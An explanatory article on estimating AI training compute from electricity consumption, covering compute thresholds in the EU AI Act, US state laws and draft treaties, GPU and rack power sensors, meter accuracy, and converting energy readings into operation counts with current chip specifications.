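# Estimating AI training compute from electricity consumption

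## What electricity can reveal about AI training

Estimating AI training compute from electricity consumption means using the energy a group of computers consumed to work out how many arithmetic operations they performed. Every operation a chip performs uses energy, so the electricity supplied to a data centre limits how much computing it can do and gives some indication of how much it did. These estimates matter because several laws and draft treaties impose duties or prohibitions on AI models based on how much computation was used to make them.

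### Basic terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The computers run examples through the model (the forward pass), work out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, and both can run on the same AI chips. These are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many thousands of these operations at once. Researchers often give a site's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it.

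An operation is one multiplication or addition. It is called a FLOP when it uses floating-point numbers, which a computer stores much like scientific notation. A count of FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of these operations performed per second. A number format specifies how many bits represent each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, while FP8 and INT8 use 8, and INT8 holds only whole numbers. Shorter formats are less exact, but a chip can usually perform more operations per second and per unit of energy with them.

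Electrical units also distinguish a total from a rate. A joule is an amount of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules.

In guidelines for companies that must estimate their own training compute, the European Commission (2025) takes the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes that chips achieve half of their peak in practice. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 640 years on a single H100 or 23 days on 10,000 of them.

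### Compute thresholds in laws and draft treaties

Lawmakers use training compute because it is sometimes a proxy for the risk a model poses (Scher and Thiergart, 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). The proxy is imperfect, but a developer can estimate training compute before training ends, when there is no complete model to test.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model that generates language, images or video generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A provider can contest that presumption with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for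 general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

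In the United States, the usual regulatory threshold for AI training is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced it in October 2023, requiring developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but some state laws use the same threshold. California, New York and Illinois all regulate models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

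Only one of these three laws, California's SB 53, was in force in early December 2026. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. New York's RAISE Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Most of the Illinois law, which the governor signed in July, takes effect the same day. It also requires independent audits, which Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law. Congress could still override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bill, circulated in June, that would override state laws for three years.

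Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counts only a handful of models trained with more than 10^26 operations so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Draft treaties go further and would forbid some training runs outright. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for verifying them. Four specify thresholds: a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), a plan for a "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (2025).

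| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Computing speed that triggers licensing or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s |

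The compute limit in the strictest prohibition is one-thousandth of the limit in the loosest. This difference matters because a method that can detect a training run of 10^27 operations from its electricity use may be useless for a run of 10^22.

### The basic equation

The calculation itself is one multiplication:

operations = chip energy (in joules) × operations per joule

The second term, the conversion factor, depends on the chip, the number format and what the chip is doing. Because it can change from moment to moment, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) expresses the equation as a sum over time. The verifier multiplies the chips' power draw at each instant by their estimated efficiency at that instant, then adds up the results over the whole period.

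Suppose a group of chips draws 10 megawatts for 23 days. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about that much power. The chips use 2 × 10^13 joules, or about 5.6 gigawatt-hours. If they perform 5 × 10^11 operations per joule (a round number for illustration), they perform 10^25 operations in total. If the true conversion factor is twice as high, so is the total, and an error of that size is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the EU's threshold.

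The same round number can be used to convert the thresholds into running time at the 10-megawatt site. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 230 days, and a run of 10^27 would take more than six years. The prohibited level in Scher and colleagues' draft, 10^24, would take a little over two days, and their monitoring level, 10^22, would take 33 minutes.

The European Commission describes two other ways to estimate training compute, which a developer would probably prefer for its own models. One multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their average utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieve. The Commission's example is an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA's older A100 chips. At a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The other method starts from the model's design. For many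 large language models, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers usually keep parameter and token counts secret. Outsiders can check the number of chips and hours more easily, but those figures alone give only an upper limit on training compute, because utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, according to Baker and colleagues. Power draw gives some indication of where in that range the chips were.

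### What the law counts and what the chip does

Even if the energy measurement and conversion factor were perfect, they would only give the number of hardware operations, meaning all the operations the chips executed. Legal thresholds usually concern model FLOP, the operations that the training algorithm requires. The two numbers can differ a lot even when the developer is honest.

The main reason is recomputation. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, which the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again when needed. Of the six operations per parameter and token, about two belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the total to about eight, a third more work for the same trained model. If crashes also force the developer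 to redo an eighth of the run, a model with 10^25 declared model FLOP will have taken 1.5 × 10^25 hardware operations.

A verifier who compares those two numbers finds 5 × 10^24 undeclared operations. These could be recomputation and crash recovery, or a second, secret training run five times larger than the largest one Scher and colleagues' draft would permit, and total energy use would be the same in either case.

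The European Commission says explicitly that developers need not count recomputation. Other items on its list also pull the legal figure away from the meter:

- Safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of helper models (such as the reward models that score outputs during training) use electricity but do not count.
- Generating private synthetic training data does count, including samples the developer throws away, and this may have happened in another building on another meter.
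- All operations count equally whatever their number format, although their energy costs differ.

Under California's rule, a model's training compute includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. A model could therefore pass the compute threshold months after its first training run ended.

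A site's electricity readings are hard to compare with a compute threshold, which applies to a single model. One model's total compute may be spread over several sites and many months, and one site may work on dozens of models. The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, but recomputation alone can exceed that margin.

### Why verifiers want to measure power anyway

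Electricity is useful to measure because chips cannot compute without it. Software logs can be false, and a chip can misreport its own activity if its maker or owner has tampered with it. Nearly all the power a site uses leaves the building as heat, so measuring that heat can help catch a false power reading. Baker and colleagues suggest checking metered power against the cooling equipment, the electrical equipment and the heat a site gives off, and having inspectors look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

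A meter can also sit outside the operator's computers. It needs no access to model parameters, training data or code, which a company or a rival state would refuse to show, and it can be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues borrow an arrangement from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors would read the instruments on site under the owner's supervision, and the owner could open a random sample to check that they do nothing besides metering.

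Power measurement is one part of Baker and colleagues' scheme, which has six layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could circumvent the layers that rely on chips and sensors. They say that suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still have to be developed or identified.

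### Three different questions

People who propose power monitoring often want to use it to answer different questions, and showing that it works for one question does little to show that it works for the others.

When the operator of a known site has declared its work, the question is how much computation ran there. Baker and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating the total, subtracting what the declared work explains, and checking whether enough is left over for a violation. They offer two ways to do this using quantities alone.

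The simpler method uses the meter only to tell whether chips are active. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 10^25 model FLOP. If the verifier assumes that the run achieved 50% of peak speed, the run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours, and more than a fifth of the total remains unexplained. At an assumed 40%, the run accounts for nearly all of it. The verifier should assume a high figure, because an operator that trains more efficiently than assumed could use the spare chip-hours for undeclared work. But an honest operator with mediocre engineering would then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues propose estimating what efficiency is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the operator reach it.

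The other way uses the basic equation to estimate hardware operations, then limits how many of them the operator may attribute to each declared model FLOP. If the verifier allows no repeated work, the honest run described above has 5 × 10^24 unexplained operations because of recomputation. Allowing a ratio of 1.5 removes that gap, but an operator who recomputes nothing could then hide the same number of operations of undeclared work. The protocol could forbid recomputation, but this would make training substantially less efficient. Inference doesn't normally have this problem, since it has no backward pass to recompute for.

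A core problem for this approach, according to Baker and colleagues, is that even with physical measurements, "there is no simple way to deduce an AI chip's rate of computation". They think it may be feasible to model the relationship between the measurements and the rate of computation with small error bars for any given workload, but the workload is often what is in dispute. The ambiguity bound, which is how much an accurate reading can leave hidden, also depends on the workload. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would switch off chips whose use nobody can verify and then check continuously that they stay off. This check avoids the problem because a reading near zero needs no conversion factor.

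If a treaty permitted inference but forbade large training runs, a verifier would need to know what kind of computation ran as well as the total. Baker and colleagues' third form of compute accounting compares the pattern of power draw over time, perhaps along with network traffic, with the pattern that the declared work should produce. The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the same work on similar hardware that it trusts. Nobody has yet settled whether an operator could do the declared work in fewer chip-hours while keeping its outward pattern the same. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying chip activity from measurements like power is "likely difficult" against a well-resourced state. They think it could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would supply correctly labelled examples to learn from.

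*Does an unknown site exist?* Inspectors have no meter to read at an undeclared site, so the evidence has to come from the electricity grid or other signs of a large load. They must begin with thousands of ordinary customers who also use a lot of power around the clock. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include power monitoring for this purpose. Baker and colleagues, who emphasise power sensors at declared sites, are not among the five. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds drop, since a smaller site looks more like any other commercial building. Scher and Thiergart would instead put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory onwards. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and many small data centres can increasingly work together on one training run, so there may be no single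 conspicuous load to find.

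## Choosing where to measure and with which instrument

Someone could install a meter at several points between the power grid and an AI chip. The readings would differ because most of these points also feed other equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's plans for a 150-megawatt cluster with about 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs, each with a planned limit of 960 watts. A rack's power budget works out at about 1,370 watts per GPU, because the rack also contains ordinary processors, network cards, switches and fans. The whole site's capacity works out at about 1,800 watts per GPU, which also covers cooling, storage and the network between racks. A verifier who assumed the chips used all of the site's electricity would overestimate the number of operations by nearly 90%.

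A meter close to the chip therefore needs less correction, but it also sits deeper inside equipment that the operator controls.

### How a GPU measures its own power

Most modern NVIDIA GPUs have a power sensor on their circuit board. Current enters the board through shunt resistors, which have a very small, known resistance. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across each resistor, and dividing that voltage by the resistance gives the current. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found resistors of five thousandths of an ohm on one gaming model. If the voltage across such a resistor is 50 millivolts, the current is 10 amperes, which is 120 watts on a 12-volt supply. Some older and cheaper cards lack these resistors and estimate power from how busy the parts of the chip are.

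The card and its driver average these samples and pass the result to the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a set of functions that other programs can call. Many researchers read the result through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with the driver and, according to NVIDIA, relies on NVML for much of what it does.

NVML reports power in milliwatts and, on some cards, a running total of energy in millijoules. NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for NVML, describes the power reading as covering the GPU and associated circuitry such as memory. The reading excludes the rest of the server. On chips newer than the A100, the standard reading is an average over one second. The same entry gives an accuracy of ±5%, but only for two GPU generations more than a decade old.

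The energy total is more convenient, since a verifier could read it before and after a job and subtract. But *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) found it on data-centre cards and on server cards of the recent Blackwell generation, but not on workstation or consumer cards. The nvidia-smi tool had wrongly reported that the Blackwell server cards lacked it too. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) examined NVIDIA's GB10, a small chip that combines a processor and a GPU, and found data on temperature, clock speed and activity but no energy or power reading for the processor, the memory or the whole chip.

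### How much of the time the sensor measures

Yang and colleagues carried out the broadest test of these sensors, covering more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models from 12 generations, including ten A100s and ten H100s. For about 20 cards they had physical access to, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the card and sampled it 5,000 times a second.

Yang and colleagues' test program switched the GPU between high and low power in a regular cycle. If a card gives a new reading every 100 milliseconds and the cycle is equally long, readings that average the whole interval should stay flat, halfway between high and low. The readings were flat on the RTX 3090, a gaming card. On the A100 they swung up and down, so each one had to cover only part of the interval. The researchers worked out how long each card's averaging window was by simulating different windows and finding the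 best match to the readings.

| GPU | New reading every | Time each reading covers | Share of run time sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal and Volta generations (such as the V100) | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| Turing generation | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| Other Ampere cards, and the RTX 4090 | 100 ms | 100 ms or 1 s, depending on driver and setting | 100% |
| H100 | 100 ms | 25 ms on the "instant" setting; the default averages over 1 s | 25% |
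| GH200 (a GPU and a processor in one package) | 100 ms | 20 ms for the GPU, 10 ms for the processor | 20% and 10% |

These gaps can badly distort short measurements. When Yang and colleagues ran the same program four times on an A100, each run lasted about a third of a second and the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts. On the GH200, the "instant" reading was supposed to show GPU power, but it also rose when only the CPU was working.

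The sensors also had a second error that appeared even when power was constant. NVIDIA documented an accuracy of within 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to the load and usually within 5%, which is 35 watts at the H100's maximum of 700 watts. They attribute it to small differences between shunt resistors, and found no pattern by model or manufacturer. Some of the measured error may come from their external meter, whose rated error of half an ampere is 2% of a 300-watt load at 12 volts. For any one card, though, the sensor's readings were almost perfectly linear with the meter's, so a verifier could remove most of the error by calibrating that card.

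To see what this means for energy totals, they ran nine workloads, including image recognition, language processing and signal processing. Running each workload once and accepting the nvidia-smi figures gave an average error of 39.27%. They then used a corrected procedure:

1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. If the sensor has gaps, insert eight short delays so that its windows fall on different parts of the program.
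2. Do this four times, with a random pause between trials.
3. Discard the readings from the period when the sensor was still responding to the start of the program, and shift the rest in time to line up with what the GPU was doing.

This cut the average error to 4.89%, roughly what the resistors alone would explain.

A verifier can't insert pauses into someone else's training run. But a 23-day run produces about 20 million readings per GPU, so the sampled quarter of the run should normally resemble the rest. It may not if the work repeats in step with the sensor. When Yang and colleagues used a 100-millisecond cycle on the A100, the standard deviation of the energy error reached 30%. Training also repeats in a regular cycle, so it could produce similar errors. The effect is probably smaller across thousands of chips, because each sensor starts sampling when its machine boots, so they wouldn't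 all miss the same part of the cycle.

### Newer tests and a dispute about the energy counter

Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's running energy total avoids the sampling problem. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* treats it as exact for its purpose, since the hardware does the summing. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also prefers it, because power averaged over a second cannot show short bursts of work. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) disagrees for the A100 and H100, because if the sensor measures only a quarter of the time, a total built from its samples has the same gaps.

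*MelT* (2026) compared the energy total with an estimate from sampled power and found that they agreed to within 1%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both figures come from the same board and could share an error. Yang and colleagues checked the power readings, but not the energy total, against an external meter, so their study doesn't establish whether the total is accurate either.

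Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) compared the H100's own readings with an external meter in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*. They attached a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s and trained 500 small image models on one of them. When they first collected the GPU's readings by calling nvidia-smi ten times a second, the correlation with the meter was only 0.64 over single passes through the training data, which took about 12 seconds on average. The main cause was missing data, as nvidia-smi delivered ten readings or fewer in 39% of the passes. When they called NVML directly, the correlation rose to 0.99.

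A high correlation doesn't rule out a constant bias, and nvidia-smi consistently gave lower energy figures than the meter. The median shortfall was 8.3 watt-hours, about 12% of the median training run's 67 watt-hours. However, the meter measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues had to subtract an estimate for the other components. An error in that estimate would also look like a sensor error. Their GPU was also lightly loaded, drawing 146 to 305 watts, and large-scale training would draw far more.

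In tests of other chips, on-board power readings mostly track external measurements well under steady loads. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, found an almost perfectly linear relationship between the two for NVIDIA's L40 and Quadro RTX 5000. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes a fast external meter and reports that its measurements closely matched the on-board readings of AMD's W7700. They reasonably matched those of NVIDIA's RTX 4000 Ada, although that card's readings were too slow to show fine detail. None of these tests covers the on-board sensor of the B200 or GB200. For the GB200, the best public evidence comes from Meta's rack-level measurements.

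### Servers and racks

Measuring at the server's power input includes everything that the GPU sensor leaves out. When Kocher and colleagues subtracted the GPU, processor and memory readings from their server's total power, 783 watts remained at idle and 941 watts under a stress test. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) used GPU readings to predict the energy a whole system consumed while running language models. The average error was between 28.5% and 44.2%, depending on the model.

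Losses during voltage conversion create another gap. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) compared sensors inside AMD's MI250X GPUs with meters on the server boards of Frontier, an American supercomputer. The GPU sensors consistently read about 9% lower. The board meters measure power before a large step down in voltage, which McDaniel and colleagues expect to waste 5% to 10%, so both sets of readings can be right. In product testing, the board meters were accurate to within 5% on Frontier and within 1% on a newer system called Portage.

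The two kinds of sensor also differ in speed. AMD's energy counter updates every millisecond and the board meters every 100 milliseconds. But the power figure AMD's software reports for the MI250X took several seconds to reflect a jump from idle to full power, because the chip's firmware smooths it. McDaniel and colleagues got much finer time resolution by dividing the increase in the energy counter by the elapsed time.

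Meta needed accurate rack readings because figures that were too high would lead it to leave scarce power unused. Each rack's power supply contains a metering chip that samples voltage and current, calculates power and sends a result every 100 milliseconds. The power supply averages these results over one second, and Meta logs the average every few seconds.

Ardestani and colleagues checked these logs in two ways. They connected an oscilloscope, which records rapid electrical changes, to the input of a single rack. They also compared the total of the readings from all the racks on one power panel with the reading from the panel's own sensor. The power supplies read too high in both tests. The researchers think the likely causes are differences in averaging and deliberate caution by the power supply's designers, since a reading that is too low could lead to an overload.

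Meta corrected the bias by taking the 70th percentile of the power-supply readings in each minute (the value that 70% of readings fall below), because this came closest to the panel sensor. A verifier shouldn't simply copy this correction, because Meta was trying to match the panel's highest readings to stay within its electrical limits, whereas compute accounting needs the average over time. It is more useful for a verifier to copy the method of checking, by comparing many cheap meters with one better meter upstream for the type of rack and workload in question.

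### Switchboards and the utility meter

Further upstream, each meter covers more equipment. In Meta's cluster, a power panel can supply up to 197.5 kilowatts, enough for a few racks. A main switchboard carries about 3 megawatts, of which Meta planned 2.7 for computing equipment and 0.3 for cooling and other mechanical systems. A switchboard reading therefore combines the power used by chips and cooling unless the cooling has a separate meter. Meta's power-management software records the power draw at such devices every second.

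The utility bills the site using a revenue meter that covers the entire site's consumption. Standards sort these meters into accuracy classes named after the permitted error as a percentage of the reading. The table applies the three tightest common classes to a site that draws a constant 100 megawatts, using round figures of 1 kilowatt per H100 and 5 × 10^11 operations per joule.

| Accuracy class | Possible error at 100 MW | Equivalent number of H100s | Operations that error could represent in a year |
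|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 kW | 100 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 0.2 | 200 kW | 200 | 3.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.5 | 500 kW | 500 | 7.9 × 10^24 |

Even a class 0.1 meter could, in the worst case, miss more computation in a year than Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would permit in a single training run. The missed computation would still be a very small share of the site's yearly total of about 1.6 × 10^27 operations. If every on-board sensor at the site read 5% low, the missing power would be 5 megawatts, ten times the error of a class 0.5 meter.

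The class applies only to the meter and only under specified conditions. At 100 megawatts, the meter connects through transformers that scale down the current and voltage and add their own errors. Revenue meters also typically record energy in blocks of several minutes to an hour, often 15 minutes. These readings are fine for a total but far too infrequent to show individual training steps. The utility's meter measures only electricity from the grid, so a site with its own gas turbines or solar panels needs meters on those too.

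### Who controls the reading

The on-board sensor is attractive to a verifier because it is already installed, measures each GPU separately, and excludes most of the overhead. But its reading passes through NVIDIA's circuit and firmware, a driver, the operator's server and usually the operator's network before it reaches anyone else, and the verifier must trust all of them. People who overclock gaming cards already alter the shunt resistors to get past the card's power limit, according to Yang and colleagues, so an owner with physical access could tamper with the circuit.

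Ordinary software updates can also change what power readings measure. In 2023, one NVIDIA driver changed the standard power reading on many cards from a one-second average to a 100-millisecond average, and later drivers changed it back. A verifier who didn't know this could mistake the effect of an update for a change in the workload.

A power supply is little better, because the operator still chooses it and collects its data. By contrast, the verifier can buy or build an external meter for a rack or panel, calibrate it in its own laboratory, seal it and read it without any of the operator's software. Baker and colleagues see a similar trade-off in their wider comparison of verification methods. They expect that security features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error, but insecure chips might have to be replaced first, whereas external devices could work with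 untrusted chips. These on-chip features mainly record what the chip computes, but the same argument applies to its power sensor.

The operator doesn't control the utility's meter, and the utility loses money if the meter reads low. This makes it a good independent check in domestic regulation. It is less useful in a treaty between rival states, where the government under inspection may own or control the utility.

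Operators also have reason to distrust a verifier's meter, because one that samples rapidly near the chips might reveal confidential details of the workload. Baker and colleagues therefore want all parties to vet such sensors extensively and limit the sensors' capabilities. A meter that samples slowly and measures a whole row of racks would reveal much less.

At a declared site, it is probably best for the operator to supply detailed on-board readings and for the verifier to check their sum against a sealed meter upstream. The sum should be lower than the meter reading by a fairly stable amount, like the 9% on Frontier plus the power of the other equipment. If the gap changes without explanation, the verifier has something specific to investigate. The check limits how far the operator can misstate the total, but it can't show whether the operator has divided that total correctly between individual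 chips.

| Question | Meter it needs | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much computation ran at a declared site? | Sealed meters owned by the verifier, on racks or panels that feed only computing equipment, with the site's main feed as a check | Accurate totals with most of the overhead excluded | The reading still includes processors, networking and fans |
| What kind of computation was it? | A sealed meter in the same place, fast enough to show the rise and fall of training steps | The evidence is in the pattern over time | A fast meter may expose confidential information |
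| Does an undeclared site exist? | Utility and grid meters | Nobody can install a meter inside a site they haven't found | They measure all kinds of customers and miss electricity generated on site |

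## Converting joules into operations

Even with a trusted energy reading, a verifier still has to work out how many operations the chip performed per joule. The usual starting point is the chip's specification sheet, which lists a peak speed in FLOP/s and a rated power in watts. Dividing the speed by the power gives operations per joule. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, with a peak BF16 speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Its theoretical best is therefore about 1.41 × 10^12 operations per joule, or one operation for every 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

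Real training runs fall well short of this. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and they don't always draw their rated power. The estimate therefore needs two corrections:

operations per joule = peak FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ watts actually drawn

An H100 that runs at 40% of its peak speed while drawing 700 watts performs 5.7 × 10^11 operations per joule. If it draws only 560 watts at the same speed, it performs 7.1 × 10^11 operations per joule.

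Rated power is a poor guide to what a chip draws. NVIDIA defines it as a level for planning cooling and infrastructure, and "not a prediction of observed workload power". Operators also set their own limits. Meta planned a 960-watt limit for its GB200s, which is 80% of the chip's maximum, because Ardestani and colleagues projected that each chip would lose less speed than power, which would leave power for more chips in the same building. They found that a lower limit made almost no difference to the speed of matrix multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of input. Two sites with identical chips can therefore have different conversion factors just because their operators set different power limits.

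Utilisation is usually the larger unknown, since it depends on the operator's software as well as the hardware. One of the open research problems that Baker and colleagues list is to predict the best utilisation a given cluster could achieve on a given workload, and the power it would draw while doing so.

### Peak figures for current chips

The table gives uncorrected peak figures. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, and the last three columns are in trillions of operations per joule. A dash means that the chip has no native support for the format or that the maker gives no rate for it.

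| Chip and year | Watts | BF16 or FP16 speed | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | BF16 or FP16 per joule | FP8 per joule | FP4 per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA V100 (2017) | 300 | 125 | – | – | 0.42 | – | – |
| NVIDIA A100 (2020) | 400 | 312 | – | – | 0.78 | – | – |
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 700 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 1.41 | 2.83 | – |
| NVIDIA B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
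| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 2,300 (reported) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15.2 |
| AMD MI355X (2025) | 1,400 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,100 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 1,085 (share of a pod) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 2.1 | 4.3 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | 1,456 (share of a system, estimated) | 752 | – | – | 0.52 | – | – |

Some of the power figures are weaker than others. The one for Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which reports that NVIDIA raised the chip's rating from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Google publishes no rated power for Ironwood, but it has said that a pod of 9,216 chips takes nearly 10 megawatts, so the figure in the table is that total divided by the number of chips. Huawei doesn't publish a rating for the 910C either, but the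 research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 of these chips draws about 559 kilowatts.

The Google and Huawei figures include power for networking and other equipment, which makes those chips seem less efficient relative to the others. Using the power of a whole NVIDIA server makes the comparison with Huawei fairer. NVIDIA gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a server with eight B200s, which lowers the B200's BF16 figure from 2.25 to 1.26 trillion operations per joule, still more than twice the Huawei figure.

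The ratio of peak speed to rated power can mislead even within a single chip design. NVIDIA sold the A100 in 400-watt and 250-watt versions with the same listed peak speeds. This gives the 250-watt card a 60% higher ratio, but it probably can't hold its peak speed for long on so little power. NVIDIA also allows operators to lower the power limits on the H100 and the B200, so the model name alone isn't enough to determine a chip's power limit.

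### Mistakes that a specification sheet invites

Chipmakers often advertise speeds twice as high as those in the table. Since the A100, NVIDIA's chips have been able to skip multiplications by zero when a model's parameters include two zeros in every group of four. The advertised speed "with sparsity" counts the skipped multiplications. Developers rarely train large language models this way, so an estimate should use the dense rate, which assumes no skipping, rather than the sparse rate, which would double the result.

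The labels that distinguish sparse from dense throughput are easy to miss. NVIDIA's specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for BF16, followed by an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100*, a guide for users of its computing cluster, explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity" and that the dense value is half the listed figure.

NVIDIA also mixes sparse and dense figures on one page about its eight-chip boards. For BF16, it lists a sparse figure of 36 quadrillion FLOP/s for the B200 board and a dense figure of 32 quadrillion for the newer Rubin board. The B200 board's dense figure is only 18 quadrillion, so the Rubin board is faster, although the listed figures make it look slower.

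Halving a chip's sparse speed doesn't always give its dense speed. NVIDIA lists Rubin's FP4 speed as 50 quadrillion FLOP/s for inference, which is sparse, and 35 quadrillion for training, which is dense. Halving the inference figure would give 25 quadrillion, nearly 30% too low. Published specifications can also contain misprints. NVIDIA's carbon-footprint summary for the B200 board lists 600 quadrillion FLOP/s in FP32, a thousand times the figure on its product page.

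A subtler error is to divide the speed at one power setting by the power drawn at another. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs and a total BF16 speed of 160 quintillion FLOP/s, or 1.6 × 10^12 operations per joule for the whole site. That total assumes that every chip runs at its peak speed. But NVIDIA rates a 72-GPU rack at 227 kilowatts on its highest power setting, so 40,000 GPUs on that setting would need about 126 megawatts before cooling. The design fits them into 100 megawatts by managing power so that they don't all draw their maximum at once. At peak speed, a rack on the highest setting would perform 1.27 × 10^12 operations per joule.

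### Why narrower number formats use less energy

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a string of significant digits. To multiply two of them, a chip adds the exponents, which takes little energy, and multiplies the digits, which takes more. As in long multiplication, it combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other. BF16 has 8 significant binary digits, so this takes 64 small products. The FP8 variant that developers most often use in training has 4 digits and needs 16 products, while FP4 has 2 digits and needs 4.

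With narrower numbers, the chip also moves fewer bits between the memory and the arithmetic circuits. But other uses of energy shrink less or not at all. The chip usually adds up the products in a wider format to limit rounding errors, and it still has to schedule the work and power its idle circuits. This helps explain why peak operations per joule have typically doubled with each halving of the format's width, rather than quadrupling as the count of small products would suggest.

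A chip's speed in each format also depends on how much circuitry its maker gives that format. FP8 is twice as fast as BF16 on the H100 and B200, and more than four times as fast on Rubin. The B300, an updated B200, has the same dense BF16 and FP8 speeds but is 50% faster in dense FP4.

INT8 throughput, by contrast, fell after the B200. The B200 can perform 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, but the B300 can perform fewer than 200 trillion and Rubin 250 trillion. At 2.3 kilowatts, Rubin would perform about 70 times as many FP8 operations as INT8 operations per joule. A verifier therefore can't assume that all 8-bit operations use about the same energy, even though the American state laws count integer and floating-point operations alike.

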